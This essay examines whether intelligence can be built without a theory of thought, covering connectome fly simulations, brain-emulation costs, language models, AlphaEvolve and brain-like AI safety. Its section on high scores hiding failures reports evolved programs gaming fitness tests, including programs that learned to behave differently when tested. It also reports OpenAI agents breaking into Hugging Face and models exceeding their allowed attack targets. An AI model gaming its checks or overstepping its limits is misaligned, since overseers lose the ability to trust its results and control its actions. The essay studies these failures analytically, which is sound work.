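Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon's announcement within two weeks by building an absurd model. She wanted people to be careful in interpreting this kind of work, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly. They randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body and fed them to the worm's sensory neurons. An artificial network then learned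 to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched recordings of real flies.

The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Training changed only the added network and left the worm's connections fixed. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that a simulated brain works like the animal's, at least when a trained network lies between the brain and the body.

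Eon's method differs in that its fly has a fly's brain and uses neurons with known effects on movement. The sphinx weakens the video as evidence more than it weakens Shiu and colleagues' model, which they had tested against living flies without giving it a body.

### The complete male fly and its video games

Eon relied on ready-made controllers partly because its connectome left out the nerve cord, a fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg and wing movements. On 3 September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Google and their collaborators published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It contains about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. With brain and cord in one map, a simulation could in principle generate leg movements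 without ready-made controllers.

Within days, people were posting videos of the connectome playing Doom and Minecraft, controlling a robot, and slicing blocks in time to music in Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked. He found that most of those with available code did not run a full loop, in which sensory input drives the brain, the brain drives movement, and movement changes the sensory input. The Beat Saber fly's creator said that it had over-learned a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that trained a flexible program on top of it or altered its connection strengths by gradient descent.

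He still enjoyed the videos and thought some of the experiments with learning might lead to real science. But he considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### Testing with scrambled wiring

A simple control could settle most of these doubts. The experimenter keeps the body, the controllers and any training the same, but reassigns the brain's connections at random. If the fly still walks or plays as well as before, the original wiring did not contribute to its performance.

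Shiu and colleagues ran this control on their model without a body, shuffling the connection strengths while keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled wiring. The fly's wiring clearly matters for this response, though a complete shuffle is easy to outperform because it scatters the strong connections that lead from taste to movement.

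Embodied flies have had less scrutiny, and Eon's account includes no such control. Brunton and colleagues, who used a worm's brain to make a fly walk, wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced it, but they didn't try one. One reviewer asked them to test random and shuffled networks. Another pointed out that a worm's wriggling also depends on rhythmic signals, so the worm's wiring might have helped the fly to walk.

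A more demanding control would shuffle connections only within classes of neuron, changing each neuron's particular partners but keeping the wiring rules the same. If a fly brain still worked after that, a builder would need to know only the rules, as the strongest form of the claim requires. Results from the motion-detecting circuit suggest that the brain would work less well, because models that included only which cell types connect predicted real activity poorly even after training.

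### Cortex built from statistics

Nobody has a complete map of a mammal's brain, so the largest simulations draw their connections from statistics. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published one of the simplest examples. They divided about 77,000 identical model neurons into eight groups, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers of cortex. A table of 64 numbers gave the chance of a connection from each group to every group, including itself. The network settled into irregular firing at different rates in different layers, much as real cortex does at rest.

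Blue Brain used far more detail. Its best-known model, from 2015, represented about 31,000 neurons in a piece of young rat cortex, with realistic branches and some 37 million synapses. The team had measured only a small fraction of the connections, and inferred the rest from rules about where branches come close to each other. When they lowered the simulated calcium level from that of typical brain-slice experiments towards that of a living brain, the network changed from large synchronised bursts to irregular firing, and near the transition it reproduced several findings from living animals. But the model didn't perform tasks such as seeing, remembering or deciding. Henry Markram, who led the project, had said in 2009 that a human brain could be built in ten years. Blue Brain ended in 2024, still simulating parts of rodent brains, and a reviewer of the digital sphinx paper called the project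 a failure.

That verdict seems too harsh on the science but about right for the forecast. A slab of cortex with no eyes, no muscles and nothing to learn couldn't have done anything useful, even if every cell had been simulated perfectly. Later projects have mostly increased the scale. The supercomputer model announced in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) covers a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. It is meant for virtual experiments, for example on disease, and not for producing behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues mention simulations approaching the size of a human brain, which use simplified neurons and mainly test whether computers can run models that large.

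Useful behaviour has appeared when builders added something the statistics lack. The model of mouse visual cortex by Chen, Scherr and Maass learned its five tasks through gradient descent. Spaun, a 2.5-million-neuron model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, could recognise digits, remember lists and write answers with a simulated arm. Eliasmith's team had worked out in advance what each part should compute and set the connections accordingly, so Spaun depended on the kind of theory that emulation is supposed to avoid.

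These results suggest that a builder can work out from wiring rules how active a piece of brain should be, but that its abilities depend on the strengths of individual connections. Emulation would copy those strengths from a brain that had already learned.

### What a mouse or a human would take

Copying the strengths of a mammal's synapses requires a far larger scan than anyone has made. Zanichelli and colleagues give most of the figures below. The computing figures for humans are the mouse figures scaled up by the number of neurons, so they are probably too low if human neurons have more synapses to simulate.

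| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Largest piece mapped to the level of synapses | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain |
| Storage for a full scan | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |
| Most neurons recorded at once | About 1 million, twice a second | Tiny areas only, in patients |
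| Computing speed for real time | About 10¹⁴ operations per second | About 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,200 to 2,500 terabytes |

Computing is the easiest part of copying a brain. A single modern graphics card can already do the arithmetic needed to simulate a mouse brain, but holding the data would take about four to seven cards, and moving signals between them quickly enough is a further problem. These figures assume fairly simple neurons, with at most five segments each. If the chemistry inside cells matters, the computation required rises by many orders of magnitude.

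Mapping a brain is expensive, mainly because people have to correct the mistakes software makes in tracing neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, while corrections would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so imaging one at the same speed would take about 270,000 years of microscope time.

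The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Mapping the worm cost about 16,500 dollars per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about 100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about one dollar by 2030. It uses budgets of 1 billion dollars for a mouse and 100 billion for a human as thresholds, or about 14 dollars per mouse neuron and just over one dollar per human neuron. Newer software makes far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it has brought the cost of corrections down to about the cost of imaging. But the projection assumes that costs will fall another hundredfold within five years, for neurons that are much larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

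Recording neural activity is a harder problem than cost. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm. Light scatters in a large brain and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect complete recordings of a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. But researchers can take years to image a dead brain under a microscope. The team therefore proposes to study flies, worms and zebrafish in which researchers can measure everything, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its responses, and apply that knowledge to scans of larger brains.

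This plan would replace the missing recordings with a general theory of how the brain's components work, still without requiring anyone to explain thought. But it assumes that rules learned from a fish or a fly hold for human neurons, and it needs scans that show molecules as well as wiring. Electron microscopes mostly can't produce such scans. Expansion microscopy may be able to, because it swells the tissue so that ordinary light can pick out individual synapses and labelled proteins.

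The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), suggests that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons are plausible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. That seems possible for the fly, given how well such a simple model already works, but the worm's history is a reason for caution. Eon announced in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. By the Wellcome Trust's figures, 20 microscopes would have finished less than half the imaging by then.

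## What AI systems in use show about building without a theory

No brain emulation can yet do more than a small part of what an insect does. The most capable AI systems are large language models, and their builders have no theory of thought either. The claim has two parts, and the success of these models bears differently on each. The general part is that people can build an intelligent machine without knowing the cognitive function of its circuits. The specific part is that a rough description of the brain's neurons and an evolutionary search are enough to build one.

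Designers of a language model specify its architecture (how the units connect), its objective (how to measure its errors) and its training data. Gradient descent then sets the connection strengths. At first the objective is to predict the next piece of text, and later training rewards answers that people or programs judge to be good. Nobody decides which units will do arithmetic or keep track of who is speaking in a story.

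GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a recent example of what this method can produce. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports nearly perfect scores on two difficult tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds several lower scores.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
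| ARC-AGI-3, keeping its reasoning between moves | Work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar puzzles | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | The same | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate work that has many steps | 41.4% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model. The standard conditions discard the model's reasoning after every move, so that systems from different companies compete on equal terms. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra took about half as many actions per level as people did. But the nonprofit that runs the test said that even a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the real world is much more open-ended than the test's puzzles. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the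 model scored 61 points on the testing company's Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

These results are strong evidence for the general half of the claim. Astra can learn flexibly across tasks, including some nobody designed it for, although its low score on AutomationBench is a good reason to doubt that it matches people at everything. Its builders needed to know things such as which architectures train well and which behaviour to reward, but not what each circuit would contribute.

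### Why language models are weak evidence for evolving a brain

AI systems in use give much less support to the specific claim that evolutionary search can build brain-like intelligence from knowledge of how neurons are organised, partly because language models are produced by gradient descent. Evolution strategies have mostly adjusted models that gradient descent had already trained.

The architecture doesn't come from the brain either. Most language models are transformers, which compare each piece of text with the pieces before it and combine information from the relevant ones. Engineers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for translation, and it became popular partly because it runs efficiently on graphics processors. It has no equivalent of the table of connection densities an anatomist could draw up for the cortex. Its units resemble neurons only in adding up weighted inputs. Language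 models support Bostrom's bet on simple standardised elements by showing that intelligent behaviour doesn't require realistic neurons. But a network with the brain's wiring might still need them, since that wiring evolved together with real cells.

The training data may matter most. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including explanations, arguments and worked solutions. Natural selection had nothing like this when it produced the first human minds. Children also learn from other people, but they start with a brain that can learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, and the evolutionary search is supposed to find such a brain.

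Some systems have learned without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by playing against itself. It could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won. Nobody has an equally clear and complete score for general intelligence.

### Knowing how a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people understand a trained network best through how it learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and a programmer can understand every line. The trained network has millions of connection strengths. Anyone can inspect them all, but in 2019 nobody could explain how such a network told a cat from a dog.

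Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that some skills have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has a similar list for Go, because any short list would leave out many rules that matter. Researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 numbers, and people couldn't make sense of those numbers.

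A brain should be even harder to summarise, because much of what it knows doesn't follow from any general principle. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that neuroscientists study how the brain develops and learns, and focus less on which neuron connects to which. They expect the rules of development to be easier to describe, partly because the genome limits how much information those rules can contain.

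This view is encouraging for the claim because it emphasises the kinds of knowledge a builder would start from, but it is about understanding networks that already work. Engineers can describe how to train a language model in a few pages because they spent decades finding a method that works. Nobody has found the equivalent method for the brain. A theory of thought could also explain how the brain stores facts about balloons and uses them to reason, without listing every such fact.

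### Sutton's bitter lesson and the replies to it

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that theories of thought have often held AI back. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers tried to build in what people knew about the task. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use much more computing later outperformed this approach. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, searched deeply through possible moves. Sutton concludes that builders should supply only general methods of search and learning, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

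This supports the general half of the claim, but gives less support to starting from the brain. Sutton's "search" includes looking ahead in a chess game, so he isn't recommending evolutionary search in particular. His argument also implies that building in what people have discovered about the brain's wiring might help for a while and then get in the way.

Sutton allows one exception that may come from the brain. He writes that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". In a convolution, each unit receives signals only from a small patch of the layer before it, and every patch uses the same connection strengths. Suppose two layers each have one unit per pixel of a 100-by-100 image. If every unit in one can connect to every unit in the other, there are

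10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million

connection strengths to find. With patches of three by three units, there are nine. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of this kind in 1980, inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, citing convolution as evidence against his argument. He pointed out that people had designed convolution to let a network recognise an object wherever it appeared in an image. Convolution is a wiring rule that also contains a small piece of theory about vision.

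Later experiments suggest that both men were partly right. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers to recognise images without building in convolution. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. So a good wiring rule may reduce the data and computing needed, even if it isn't strictly necessary. That reduction could matter more to someone using evolutionary search, which becomes much slower as the number of relevant unknowns rises.

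Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that machines should be built on a theory of cognition. They wanted machines to start, as infants seem to, with some grasp of physical objects and other minds, and to learn by building models of causes. They cited a network that practised each Atari game for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the human player in the comparison. Astra weakens this argument because it needed fewer moves than people to learn new puzzles. But it had first learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so Lake and colleagues may still be right about how to learn from less data.

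In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, Mineault, Zador and others give a different reason for studying the brain. They worry less about whether other methods can produce intelligence than about whether the result will be as robust as a person in unfamiliar situations. They think detailed brain simulations are many years away, but warn that copying only the brain's goals or algorithms may leave out details that make it robust, because it is hard to predict which details those are. They favour methods that scale with data, so they accept a good deal of Sutton's argument.

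### When a language model proposes the mutations

Evolutionary search has become much more useful since researchers combined it with language models. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

1. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and another program that scores candidates.
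2. AlphaEvolve chooses a parent from its store of earlier programs and shows it to a language model, along with other good programs and their scores.
3. The language model suggests changes to the parent's code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the store.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

The important difference from other evolutionary searches is in step 3, where a language model can read the program and suggest a sensible change instead of mutating it at random. In one illustration, the model is asked to improve an image classifier. It proposes adding layers and changing the training method, and explains why these changes usually help.

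AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method needs 64, and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works when the entries are complex numbers. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

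For many of these problems, the system evolved a program that searches for an answer instead of evolving the answer directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that running the language model takes a lot of computation, while a search program it has written can try a huge number of possibilities with little.

Several findings suggest that the language model's knowledge is the main reason this works. The program that led to the 48-multiplication result took only 15 mutations, whereas Hillis's sorting programs took tens of thousands of generations. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of suggestions from its language models. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company that used smaller models, needed millions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models, because AlphaEvolve also gives them more information and can spend longer testing each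 candidate. AlphaEvolve also does better with better language models.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its system searches the scientific literature for ideas before changing the code, and this worked better than evolving the code alone. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies evolutionary search with language models to a problem about grids of ones and zeros, notes that AlphaEvolve relies on what its language models have already learned and doesn't train them on the problem.

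#### What the search adds

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds of suggestions. The winning program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the information that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original. This suggests that many breakthroughs depended more on what the model knew and had been shown than on a lucky mutation.

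The search was also wasteful. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The most common change was to adjust numbers in a program, although changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard method and 24 tests each. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. Selection seems to help most by finding a good structure early, and much of the later work may not need evolution.

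Systems of this kind are still producing useful results. Google's ERA, for example, generated 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the official combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). Google DeepMind reports in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its own review of the system's first year, that AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for planning the flow of electricity, raising the share of problems for which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system that evolves the written guidance it gives to coding agents but leaves the agents unchanged.

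Someone who wanted to evolve a brain could use this method and ask a language model to propose better wiring or learning rules. That would probably be much faster than random mutation. But the proposals would draw on neuroscientists' and psychologists' writing about what circuits do, so the search would use knowledge of cognitive function even if the builder had none.

### When a high score hides a failure

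A builder who doesn't know how a system works has to judge it by its score, and a high score can be misleading. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected stories from researchers whose programs had evolved to satisfy the fitness function in ways nobody wanted:

| What the researchers rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that moved fast | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
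| A program whose output was in sorted order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Output that matched a set of target files | A program that deleted the files, after which every candidate got a perfect score |
| Networks that learned which foods were poisonous | Networks that ate every other item, because food and poison always alternated |

In the most worrying case, programs evolved ways to pass a test that was meant to control their evolution. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he used in the test. He then varied the inputs, but some programs evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, so they sometimes passed. He solved the problem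 by tracking the copying rate of whole family lines.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories can't show how often such failures happen. In most cases, the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it because it was easy to see, as when a creature fell instead of walking. It would be much harder to notice that an artificial brain had learned to look intelligent only during tests.

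Evolutionary search still has this problem when it uses language models. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that candidate programs sometimes get undeserved high scores by returning a type of data the scoring program doesn't expect. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored some programs on hidden tests that the search had not used. On one programming problem, one system's rating on the hidden tests rose by 1,606 points, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its score on the tests used in the search had improved.

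Systems trained by gradient descent can also do things their builders didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then designed a test of whether a model would go beyond the targets it was allowed to attack. The previous model did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, Live Science reports. When nobody can explain why a model behaves well, its good behaviour is weak evidence about how its successor will behave.

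### How much builders can explain afterwards

Builders can sometimes work out how a system functions after the search has finished. This is easiest when the search produces a short program. One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. It gives each available machine the score

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the job. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory, the score is −5.25. An engineer can see that the formula avoids using up one resource while leaving the other idle. Google preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and people could understand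 it. It saves about 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

Trained networks are much harder to explain, but researchers have made progress since Lillicrap and Kording wrote. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It had learned to represent the numbers as angles and combine them using trigonometry. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its language models adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the answer and another determined its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

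Researchers made these discoveries about cognitive function after training had produced the circuits. But the Anthropic team said its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those explanations were incomplete. An artificial brain in software would be as open to inspection as a language model. That access may not be enough to explain how it works, since Thompson never fully explained his tone detector, a circuit of 32 cells.

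### Would brain-like AI be safer?

People who worry about powerful AI disagree about whether it should resemble the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* argues that brain-like AI could be safer, because humans are the only known example of general intelligence and can cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and cooperate. One of its proposals is to train AI through a series of challenges like those that shaped animal brains, in the hope that it would develop similar safeguards.

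*NeuroAI for AI Safety* acknowledges the objection that people also start wars and treat outsiders badly, and that a copy of the brain with some physical details wrong might behave in unexpected ways. It therefore recommends copying only the helpful properties, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds. This seems sensible, but a builder can't separate these properties from the harmful ones without knowing a good deal about which circuits or algorithms produce them. The safest version of brain-like AI would thus depend on the knowledge of cognitive function that evolutionary search is supposed to make unnecessary.

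In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom argued that taking ideas from the brain is an undesirable way to build AI. He had once hoped that a few principles from neuroscience would be enough. He still thought the method could work, but worried that it could do so before anyone properly understood the result. He objected to genetic algorithms for the same reason, since large amounts of computing could replace insight. He preferred a mathematical approach, because programmers would be more likely to have to understand what they were building and might be able to prove how it would behave. He also expected attempts at whole-brain emulation to lead to partly brain-like AI before they produced a faithful copy.

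The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the roadmap recommends borrowing parts of the brain that builders understand, while Bostrom feared that they would borrow parts they don't. His concern is more relevant to an evolved artificial brain, since builders could evolve one without understanding the parts they borrowed. But he was comparing brain-like AI with AI built from mathematical principles, and the leading systems of 2026 aren't built that way. His argument also counts against large language models, so it doesn't show that an evolved brain would be more dangerous than they are.
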